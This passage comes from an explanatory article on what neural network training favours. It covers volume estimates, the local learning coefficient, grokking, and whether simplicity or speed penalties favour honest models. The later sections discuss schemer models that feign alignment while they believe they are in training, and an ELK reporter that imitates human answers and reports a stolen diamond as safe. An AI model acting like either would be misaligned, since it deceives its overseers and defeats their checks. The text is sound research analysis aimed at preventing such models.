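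Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false, because even within one basin, SGD's endpoints are distributed differently from the posterior. Along a direction with curvature h, the posterior's spread is proportional to 1/√h, so it is twice as wide where the curvature is 1 as where it is 4. Plain gradient descent multiplies the initial spread by e^(−ht) over a training time t. If the spread starts equal in both directions, by t = 3 it is about 8,100 times as wide along the flatter one. Random noise could restore the posterior's proportions if it were equally strong in every direction, but SGD's noise is stronger in directions of higher curvature.

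They find it more plausible that volume decides between basins. On this version, the chance of ending in one low-loss region rather than another is proportional to the share of the starting distribution that the surrounding neighbourhoods occupy. They also split the odds between any two low-loss regions A and B into two parts:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (density in A / density in B)

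The density is how strongly training concentrates in a region relative to its volume. In the one-weight example, the pit has a tenth of the floor's volume but is four times as likely to be the endpoint, so the density ratio is 40 and judging by volume alone would wrongly favour the floor. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a weaker hypothesis, that the volume term is larger than the density term for suitable pairs of regions.

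A rule may also occupy many separate regions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that each region can be small if enough of them generalise alike, so a designer comparing two rules would need the total size of each rule's regions.

One reason to expect simple rules to have large totals is that they leave more weights free. For example, if the weights leading out of a hidden neuron are all zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the rule.

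### Guessing weights instead of training

If volume decides which rule training finds, then rules that random weights rarely produce should also be rare among trained networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on two-class problems in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). They defined a network's rule as the labels it gave to a set of test examples. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each fitted the training data, and counted how often each rule appeared. Then they estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce the same rule, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

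The two probabilities correlated closely for several types of network and several optimisers, including Adam. The estimated probabilities spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude, and trained networks nearly always learned one of the few most probable rules, which were simple and had low error.

This is good evidence that training avoids the vast majority of bad rules for the same reason that guessing does. It is much weaker evidence about how training chooses between two rules that are both common. If random weights favoured one of them by ten to one and SGD favoured the other by ten to one, the discrepancy would hardly show on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and batch size, which may be what matters most to a designer with two plausible rival rules.

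Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by guessing weights at random until they had networks that fitted every training example. They reported that these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD to a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of starting weights. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 training images of handwritten 0s and 7s. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard scheme that adjusts the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before.

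The original starting weights produced such large outputs that the loss was tiny as soon as a network got the training images right. The gradients then almost vanished, and SGD stopped with a boundary close to the training images. Guessing was unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which class the network picks.

So the better solutions that SGD found must take up only a small part of the weight settings that fit those 16 images. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the network helped SGD but made little difference to guessing, whereas adding layers hurt both in a similar way. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. Similarly, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for models that represent a matrix as a product of several others, the volume hypothesis fails when width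 is large compared with depth and holds when depth is large compared with width.

Sixteen images is very little data, but guessing quickly becomes impossible with more. A rule that labels at random has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of fitting n two-class examples, which is about one in four billion for 32 of them. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got to 600 images with a counting method from physics. They allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1, so that measuring volume meant counting networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and accepts the new network, with scores A′ and Q′, with probability

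min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

Since g is unknown at first, the program raises its estimate for a pair of scores each time the walk visits that pair, which pushes the walk towards rarer pairs. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the program makes smaller adjustments and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

Pakman and colleagues used three architectures and two image datasets, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. SGD's advantage over a typical network that fits the data generally shrank as the training set grew. This may explain why Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes with larger datasets, usually found that the most common solutions did at least as well on new data as SGD's.

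The optimiser's bias thus seems to matter most when data are scarce, though networks with two-valued weights and training sets of 600 images are far from ordinary practice. All of these experiments also measured accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data, so even if a large volume of networks does well on such data, most of them could follow the wrong rule.

### Measuring the volume around one network

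Neither guessing nor counting is feasible for a language model, so Scherlis and Belrose measure the region around a trained network. They treat a nearby network as equivalent if its output probabilities stay close to the original's. To measure closeness they use KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and they usually set the limit at an average of 0.01. Every network on the straight line between the two must also stay within the limit. The local volume is the probability that random starting weights would fall inside this neighbourhood of equivalent networks.

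The basic method picks a random direction and finds the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. If we ignore the starting distribution for now, the volume for a network with N weights is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions.

The average over all directions gives the right answer, but an average over any practical sample is almost certain to be far too small. Because r is raised to the power N, nearly all of the average comes from the rare directions in which the neighbourhood extends furthest, and a sample will miss them. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is that of a ball of radius 10, but a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit it to a distance of about 1.4. With just 1,000 weights, the estimate is too small by a factor of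 about 10⁸⁵⁰, and with millions of weights, the error is millions of orders of magnitude. More samples hardly help, because almost every direction gives the same distance.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions that lean towards the flatter axes and correcting for the uneven sampling. Adam's running averages of squared gradients identify those axes well enough. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so the larger of two estimates for one network is almost certainly the better one. However, nobody knows how far even the best estimate falls short. Comparing rival solutions is therefore risky, because the choice of directions might suit one network better than the other.

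For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate a local volume of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or nearly twelve factors of ten for each weight. The volume fell throughout training, as they expected, because a network that has learned more takes more information to specify.

They also trained an image network to generalise badly by adding a loss term that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of CIFAR10 images, while still requiring it to fit the ordinary training images. Its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network, even when they measured both using only the ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved the same. In principle, then, local volume can distinguish between networks with the same training score.

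For much of training, however, the badly generalising network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when their performance on held-out images also began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra loss term at first just slowed learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. Comparing two networks at different stages of learning could therefore make the worse one look simpler. The experiment also doesn't show whether SGD tends to find solutions with larger volumes, since the extra term pushed it towards the solution with the smaller volume.

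### The local learning coefficient

Local volume depends on where one sets the limit. The local learning coefficient (LLC), usually written λ, describes how fast the volume shrinks as the limit tightens. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the loss at the solution. For small c,

V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A lower λ means that more of the nearby weights remain almost as good when c becomes very small.

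Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two small examples. The loss w² is at most c for weights between −√c and √c, an interval of length 2√c, so λ = ½. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, or ½ per weight. The loss a²b² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross. The low-loss area around the cross shrinks roughly like √c, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights. 2λ therefore acts as an effective number of weights, which can be far below the actual number.

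Rescaling the weights changes sharpness but not the LLC. In the earlier model with loss ½(ab − 1)², λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though their sharpness is very different.

For a large network, researchers estimate λ by running gradient descent with added noise, tethered to the trained weights. They set the noise according to the number of examples n and record how much the average loss rises. The estimate is

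λ ≈ n × (average loss during the noisy run − loss at the solution) / log n

where log is the natural logarithm. If many nearby weights are almost as good, the noise raises the loss only a little and the estimate is low.

### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

The LLC matters for rival solutions because of a formula from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with many equivalent settings of their weights. A Bayesian learner that has seen n examples gives a region of weights a share of its posterior proportional to a quantity Z. Within the region, most of Z comes from weights whose average loss is within about 1/n of the best, and these have a volume of roughly n^(−λ). So Z is about e^(−nℓ) × n^(−λ), where ℓ is the average loss per example at the solution. Taking logarithms gives the free energy:

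−log Z ≈ nℓ + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The loss term grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples, while the complexity term grows only as log n. The learner can therefore favour a simpler, less accurate solution at first, but it always favours the more accurate one once n is large enough.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to a simple misaligned solution and a complex intended one that fits the data slightly better. If the misaligned solution's loss is higher by Δℓ per example and its LLC is lower by Δλ, the learner prefers it as long as

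n/log n < Δλ/Δℓ

As an illustration, let Δℓ be 0.01 and Δλ be 50, so that the limit is 5,000:

| Examples (n) | Cost of the extra loss (0.01n) | Saving from the lower LLC (50 log n) | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | Misaligned |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Intended |

The switch is abrupt because the difference in free energy between the two solutions determines the logarithm of their odds. The odds are even at about 54,500 examples, and 1% more data makes the intended solution about 140 times as likely as its rival. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the crossing point would be less certain in practice.

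This example is worrying because the designers made no mistake in choosing the data. The intended solution has the lowest loss, but training still favours the other one for the first 54,500 examples.

More data of the same kind does not help when two solutions fit equally well, as the equal-count and nested rules do on the bracket training strings. The loss terms then cancel, and the odds favouring the simpler solution grow as n^Δλ. With an LLC difference of 1, the 200,000 training strings would give odds of about 200,000 to 1, and doubling the number of strings would double the odds. Designers would instead have to add strings on which the rules disagree, or change the data mix so that the unwanted rule's LLC rises.

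### The mouse that heads for the corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces loss with regret, the gap between the average reward an agent earns and the best it could earn. If SGD behaves like the Bayesian learner, an agent should begin with simple behaviour with high regret and move in sudden steps to more complex behaviour with lower regret.

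Their agent is a mouse in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. It earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward is larger the sooner it arrives. In 25 training runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse typically went through three stages:

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
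| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

At each change of stage, regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC jumped. Stopping training in the second stage would produce a competent mouse with the wrong goal, even though the training episodes had included plenty of cheese outside the corner. If all the cheese is in the corner during training, the mouse never learns to seek it elsewhere, because going to the corner and going to the cheese both earn the maximum reward.

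The rise in the LLC is a success for the theory, which predicted its direction in advance, but many other accounts also predict that networks learn simple behaviour before complex behaviour. The stages also depend on the settings, and Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced both transitions. When the cheese was placed at random in 70% of episodes and the reward fell more slowly with time, the mouse skipped the corner stage. The theory gives a critical number of episodes for each switch, but how that number corresponds to SGD steps is still a guess.

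Late in the third stage, the LLC drifted down although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think that SGD was finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour. A change in the LLC can therefore mean that the model has learned a new rule, or only that it represents the old one more simply.

### Grokking as a change of basin

Grokking is a harder case for the theory because the memorising and general solutions both have training loss close to zero, so the LLC should determine which one training selects. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that a network groks by moving from a memorising basin with a higher LLC to a general one with a lower LLC.

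Researchers trained 100 small networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) from the training sums alone. After the networks had memorised those sums, the LLC peaked and then fell as accuracy on held-out sums rose. The average curvature of the loss followed the same course until the networks had generalised. Then the curvature increased while the LLC kept falling, so a researcher relying on flatness would have concluded that the solutions were getting worse.

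The evidence for the proposed ordering, in which the memorising basin has the higher LLC, is the measured curve. Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these don't establish that ordering. For the networks in this experiment, with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a generic general solution. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula is derived with the hidden layer frozen and so ignores two thirds of the weights, while the figure for the general solution would be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct neurons.

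The LLC rose as the mouse improved in the gridworld, but fell as the arithmetic networks improved. The theory allows both, because the mouse gave up simplicity for lower regret, whereas the arithmetic networks had almost no loss left to reduce. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a third pattern, which Carroll and colleagues found in transformers that infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. These transformers first approached a general solution with a low LLC and then settled on a memorising one with a higher LLC. So an engineer can't tell from a rising or falling LLC alone whether a network is getting closer to the intended rule.

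In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) question whether these solutions lie in separate basins. They trained pairs of transformers independently on addition modulo 97 and found paths between them along which the loss never exceeded 0.0015. From this they conjecture that the low-loss weights form one connected region. Training would then reach the general solution by drifting through this region until it enters the part where the loss on held-out sums is also low.

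In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues kept the network, optimiser and number of training sums the same and changed only how they divided the sums between training and testing. Since a + b equals b + a, a random split puts many sums in the training set and their mirror images in the test set. When they kept both sums of every mirrored pair in the same set, test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as they allowed more pairs to be split.

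This result fits the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues found, if we count distinct facts instead of examples. A random half of the sums includes at least one member of about three quarters of the mirrored pairs, while the restricted split includes members of only half of the pairs. The result also shows that the choice of examples can strongly affect the outcome even when the amount of data stays fixed.

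If the low-loss region is connected, there may be no ridge of high loss between the basins of rival solutions. Comparing their volumes would then require defining the boundary by the network's behaviour, as Scherlis and Belrose do with KL divergence.

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

The free-energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning, but its application to SGD is a hypothesis. A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once, while SGD follows a single path from one starting point. Levine lists the connection between the two as an open problem. It is difficult partly because plateaus in training are often at saddle points, where the loss decreases in some directions and the usual definition of the LLC doesn't apply.

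Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Under certain conditions, SGD with a constant learning rate approximately samples from a Bayesian posterior. The close correlation that Mingard and colleagues found is the broadest empirical support. The gridworld agents and Carroll's transformers also changed in the order the formula predicts.

Other evidence counts against the volume hypothesis. SGD did much better than random guessing in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and the hypothesis provably fails for some wide models. SGD can also get stuck near its starting point. Liu and colleagues trained a network first on random labels and then on the true ones, and its test accuracy was still poor. A Bayesian learner would eventually have left the region around that starting point.

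A more general problem is that switching from SGD to Adam or Muon can change which features a network relies on, even though it doesn't alter the volume or LLC of any solution under a fixed loss and starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam partly cancels the advantage that simple rules get from their larger volume, but they didn't test this. Nobody can yet calculate the density term for a given optimiser, and without it a volume estimate isn't enough to give the odds that training reaches a particular solution. The same problem affects arguments that deceptive models are likely because so many of them would fit the training data.

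Grokking also shows that SGD may take thousands of steps to reach the solution that the Bayesian posterior favours. The dataset doesn't change while a network groks, so the favoured solution doesn't change either. Even if the intended solution has the lower free energy, a training run may end before reaching it.

The simplest solution may not be the intended one. Levine notes that nothing in the theory rules out a shortcut that matches the intended behaviour only on the training distribution.

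For a small model, a team can measure the sizes of the basins of attraction directly, without theory, by training with many seeds and counting how often each rule appears. Li and colleagues made such a count with 270 bracket models, spread over several architectures and weight-decay settings. If a rule appears in 30 of 100 runs, its basin holds roughly 30% of the starting points under that training procedure. The count includes the effect of the optimiser's bias towards certain rules, which volume and LLC estimates leave out.

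Pretraining a large language model 100 times is too expensive. The team could instead take two copies of a model, use a little extra data to push each towards a different rule, and compare their LLCs on the original training data. It should first try this on small models, where it can check the prediction by counting how many training runs learn each rule.

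## Simplicity and speed penalties proposed to favour honest models

To count how often training finds each rule, a team must be able to tell the rules apart, and a thousand test strings are enough to do this for brackets. Alignment researchers worry about two rival solutions that would be much harder to detect, because they behave well wherever people can check the answers. If the training data can't distinguish these rivals from the intended solution, designers could still try a regulariser that favours the intended one for another property, such as being shorter to describe or quicker to run.

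### Two rivals with perfect scores

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano describes an AI that learns to make money for its owner and also to answer questions about the world. People can reliably answer the questions used in training. The intended solution is to report what the AI has worked out in plain language, so if the AI bought a share because it expects a merger, it mentions the merger when asked. The rival solution is to predict what a person would answer. Both give the same answers to the training questions, but they differ when the AI has noticed something that people have missed.

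Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn this into a problem about guarding a diamond. An AI runs the vault that holds the diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on break-ins simple enough for them to follow.

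The intended reporter, the direct translator, finds where the diamond is in the predictor's model of the world and states that in human terms. The alternative, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video. If a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that all is well. With perfect labels, both get the same training loss. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss.

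In the second case, a model has goals of its own and behaves as its designers want during training so that it can pursue those goals later. Evan Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), and such a model is often called a schemer. The gridworld mouse that learned to head for the corner can learn to seek cheese if training puts the cheese in other places. But a scheming mouse would go to the cheese wherever it was, as long as it believed it was in training, so more varied training may not separate a schemer from a model that shares the designers' aims.

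Christiano and colleagues expect progress on one case to help with the other, because both need a regulariser that favours an honest model over another model with the same loss.

### Counting goals and measuring their length

The usual reason for expecting schemers is that many different goals could lead a model to scheme. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, because he hopes for a reward in heaven. Very few sets of values would lead someone to follow the Bible for Jesus's or Luther's reason, but almost any long-term desire could lead someone to follow it for Pascal's.

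In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of this counting argument. The strict version is that SGD will probably select a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers would score well. The weaker, hazy version is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something rules it out. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing and thinks that much of the case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting argument.

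A related argument is that if SGD favours simple networks, it can select a schemer with the simplest suitable goal, whereas a model that shares the designers' aims must have their goal, which may be complicated. Hubinger's version assumes that the two models have the same knowledge of the world and the same planning machinery, so only their goals differ in description length.

Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so omitting one would save a millionth of the network. But a schemer can't omit the concept of what its designers want, because it has to pretend to pursue that goal. It can save only on the label that marks one of its concepts as the goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one weight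 per bit the saving is at most about 50 weights. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about when to pretend and when to stop, which could easily more than offset that saving.

Whether 50 weights matter depends on why SGD favours simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more weights for other tasks, and 50 weights in a trillion would make almost no difference. But if SGD behaved like a Bayesian learner that halves a solution's odds for every extra bit, a 50-bit difference would favour the simpler solution by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The same estimate could therefore make the simplicity argument negligible or overwhelming, and nobody knows SGD's biases well enough to say which.

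Strong selection for simplicity could also give a model trained to collect gold coins the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because it ignores the path that training takes.

### Why counting goals says little about SGD

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the counting argument by showing that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to fit the training problems and answer the rest arbitrarily has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways are wrong. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

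Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. But the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic puzzle, which is to find the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random.

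Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate component that could hold any goal. They think that describing a network as having a goal is a way of summarising its behaviour, so one can't hold the behaviour fixed and count the goals that might produce it. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The best reply is to concede that counting functions is wrong and to count settings of the weights instead. Because simple rules leave more weights free to vary, this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. A reader made this point in the discussion beneath the essay, arguing that counting and simplicity are two ways of stating the same argument. The reader also pointed out that training problems rule out most of the wrong ways to add but hardly any goals for a model that can scheme, since such a model will give the right answers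 whatever its goal.

This reply makes the argument coherent, but the argument now depends on the volume of weight space that schemers occupy, which nobody has measured. Guessing that volume from the range of possible goals could be badly wrong. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares this to biology, where hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily.

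That author still gives counting arguments some weight, and a modest form of the hazy version still holds. People who don't know what a process favours shouldn't be confident that it avoids the most common kind of outcome. This is a reason to investigate scheming, but a weak basis for thinking it likely.

### What a model learns first

The counting and simplicity arguments compare finished models. Hubinger also considers high path dependence, where the final model depends on what the network learns during training, as seems to be the case for some fine-tuned language models.

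Early in training, a model may pick up a rough substitute for the designers' goal. The substitute improves more slowly as it gets closer to that goal, because once it produces the right behaviour in 99% of cases, only the other 1% can correct it. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, and may learn that it is in training. If it has a long-term goal by then, it can raise its score immediately by acting as the designers want. Its goal then stays wrong, because it no longer makes the mistakes that would have led training to correct it.

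A schemer must pursue goals, care about the long term, understand what its designers want and know that it is in training. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, expects these traits to develop in a safer order. Language models learn from vast amounts of human text before anyone trains them to follow instructions, so they probably have a concept of their designers' aims early on. Further training can then teach them to act on that concept before they develop long-term goals. If each training task is short, a model also has little reason to care about the distant future.

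Both stories are plausible, and the order may differ between systems. A model trained from the start on long tasks with distant rewards seems more likely to develop long-term goals early than one that first learns to predict text and then to follow short instructions.

### Penalising length

A regulariser might favour the intended solution even if nobody can settle these arguments. One candidate is a penalty on description length, the measure of simplicity that motivated early interest in flat minima.

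A simplicity penalty can favour the direct translator, which only has to state how each human concept appears in the predictor, over the human simulator, which has to include a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which the penalty favours the human simulator because the predictor represents the world very differently from people. If the predictor tracks atoms, the translator has to define "person" and "room" in terms of atoms, and each further layer between the predictor's physics and ours can make the definitions longer. The length of the human simulator depends only on people, so it is shorter than the translator for a large enough predictor. Training a separate reporter for each question shortens the translation but doesn't remove the problem.

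A simplicity penalty is less likely to favour an honest reporter if the reporter can reuse the predictor's knowledge of people. A system that forecasts the world well probably already contains a good model of them. The human simulator then only has to point to the answer a person would give, and specifying this may take far fewer bits than specifying a translation between the system's concepts and ordinary language.

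A length penalty favours whichever is shorter overall, the honest model or the deceptively aligned one. Schemers can be shorter because their goals are simple, though by Carlsmith's figures this saving is small, and having to plan their deception adds length.

### Penalising time

A penalty on computation time, or speed prior, looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the direct translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from the video.

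The direct translator loses its speed advantage if the human reasoning is easy on the training questions. With a predictor of 10¹³ variables, it might have to combine so many of them that simulating a person is faster. Designers could add questions that require hard reasoning, but some are too hard to help. For example, if the answer depends on breaking a cipher, both the direct translator and the human simulator fail. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a set of questions that gives the direct translator a lasting advantage, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

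Penalties on time also disfavour schemers, which have to work out what the designers want while keeping track of their own aims. A tight limit might leave them no time to track those aims. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* sets out this argument and a rebuttal. When tasks are varied enough, penalties on length and time may both favour a network that contains its own learning process, because learning each task as it comes can require a shorter description and less computation than storing a method for all of them. That inner process could develop aims that the designers never intended.

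A penalty on time alone would also discourage generalisation. A program can look up any of a million stored answers in a sorted list with about 20 comparisons. This may be faster than computing the answer, but it doesn't work for questions that aren't in the list.

### Combining the two

Designers could penalise length and time together. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the choice between the reporters changes as the predictor grows:

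| Reporter | Length in bits | Time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Direct translator, small predictor | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Direct translator, medium predictor | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Direct translator, large predictor | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

With the small predictor, the direct translator is both shorter and faster, so either penalty favours it. With the medium predictor, the direct translator is 15,000 bits longer but saves 800,000 steps, so a combined penalty favours it as long as one bit counts for no more than 53 steps. With the large predictor, the direct translator is both longer and slower, so no weighting of the two penalties favours it.

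Hubinger reports in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that many extra penalties help the direct translator more than the human simulator. But every one Hubinger had found worked only when combined with a length penalty. None of these combinations is a complete solution if the direct translator can be arbitrarily longer than the human simulator.

The two penalties may have opposite effects on deceptive alignment, because a length penalty may favour a schemer's simple goal while a time penalty may discourage its extra reasoning. To choose how heavily to weight each penalty, designers would need to know, at least roughly, how much a schemer and an honest model differ in length and in computation time.

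### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way to cancel the advantage that predicting human answers has over honest answering because its description is shorter. As *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) recounts, the idea is to make the description of honest answering useful elsewhere in the model.

Suppose the model's knowledge of the world takes N bits, where N is about a trillion. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, because the model must translate what it knows into ordinary language. Predicting human answers takes another 1,000, because the world model already includes the people. An ordinary length penalty therefore favours predicting human answers by 9,000 bits.

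In the first step of the scheme, the model has two outputs, one honest and one that predicts human answers. Training fills in the model in two stages:

1. Specify both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, but accept only versions in which the two outputs agree on the training questions.

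Without the agreement condition, the second stage would take N/2 bits. But most ways of filling in the human part would produce people who don't use language correctly. If only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ would make the outputs agree, the condition supplies 10,000 bits of information about people. The second stage then takes only N/2 − 10,000 bits, so the total is N + 1,000, the same as for the rival. The 10,000 bits used for honest answering don't increase the total, because the model needed that information about people anyway.

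This only makes the two solutions equally favoured. The second step is meant to favour the honest one by using two labelling processes. The simple one is to ask a person what happened. The more complex one also uses sources such as extra cameras, several witnesses and help from other AI systems, and it catches some of the simple one's mistakes. Training requires the two outputs to agree only on a small set of questions that the simple process gets right. The first output must also fit a larger set, which includes some questions where the complex process corrected the simple one.

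Predicting the simple process no longer fits the data, but predicting the complex process does. Christiano supposes that this takes 2,000 bits because the complex process is harder to model. A model that predicts the complex process for both outputs takes N + 2,000 bits, while one that pairs honest answers with predictions of the simple process still takes N + 1,000. On these assumptions, which Christiano called somewhat heroic, the honest model is 1,000 bits shorter.

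The third step is to keep harmful errors out of the training data, since on a large dataset even a small advantage in fit can outweigh the length penalty. Christiano suggests comparing pairs of answers and using only comparisons where people are confident that one answer is better. Some errors would do no harm. If labellers miscount the chairs in a room because one is hidden behind a table, and the model has no information about that chair either, training on the wrong count would not favour predicting people's answers over answering honestly.

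### Hubinger's attacks on the scheme

Hubinger tested the first step as a contest. A defender proposes a prior, which is a weighting of models before seeing any data, and describes an honest model that should do well under it. An attacker then looks for a model that needs fewer bits and fits the data but behaves differently from the honest model.

A condition imposed in the second stage can supply more information than it takes to state, and an attacker can exploit this. The scheme uses the condition to make two outputs agree, but a rival model can use a different one. In one attack, the second stage produces the entire world model, subject only to the condition that it be logically consistent. Few random world models are consistent, so the condition saves a great many bits. The defender can require consistency too, but consistency may already fix some of the facts about language that agreement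 was going to supply. The savings then overlap, and agreement no longer saves as many bits as honest answering requires.

A more damaging attack is to require the model to predict one part of each training input from another part. This takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, probably including how people use language, so agreement between the outputs saves little additional complexity. Hubinger considered this probably the most fatal problem for the original version. The proposal also did not settle how to divide the world model between the two stages, and specifying that division could add enough complexity to cancel the benefit.

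The obvious repair is to impose the condition on every possible input, so that it reveals nothing about the training data. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the new version has to exempt questions that they couldn't be expected to understand. It needs a cheap way to identify those questions, and it allows two further attacks:

- **Avoiding events:** the model can describe people who never let some complicated situation arise. If nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, the model needn't specify what such a person would do.
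- **Rocks for brains:** the model can describe people who understand nothing. Every question is then exempt, so the condition holds automatically. Because this is such an easy way to satisfy it, the condition no longer supplies the bits that honest answering costs.

Hubinger thought the second attack was nearly fatal to the repaired version. A possible fix is to define a large set of basic facts without referring to the model's description of people, and to require agreement on them. Christiano had also suggested holding the honest output fixed while training adjusts the rest, which should reduce the incentive to invent simpler people. In Hubinger's formal version, this gave the intended model a twofold advantage over one that avoids events, which may not be enough.

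The attacks show that the first step doesn't reliably make the honest model as simple to specify as its rival. In Christiano's example, the second step gives the honest model an advantage of only 1,000 bits, so it can't make up for a large shortfall in the first.

### Restricting what the reporter reads

Besides penalties on length and time, *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers penalising a reporter for reading variables from late in the predictor's calculation, along with a penalty on the reporter's own computation. The human simulator depends on the predicted video, which comes at the end of that calculation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator also needs the later result of whether the theft leaves a visible clue.

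The counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could stop once it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Such a reporter can finish before the direct translator, and it reports that the diamond is safe.

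In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals into families and gives counterexamples.

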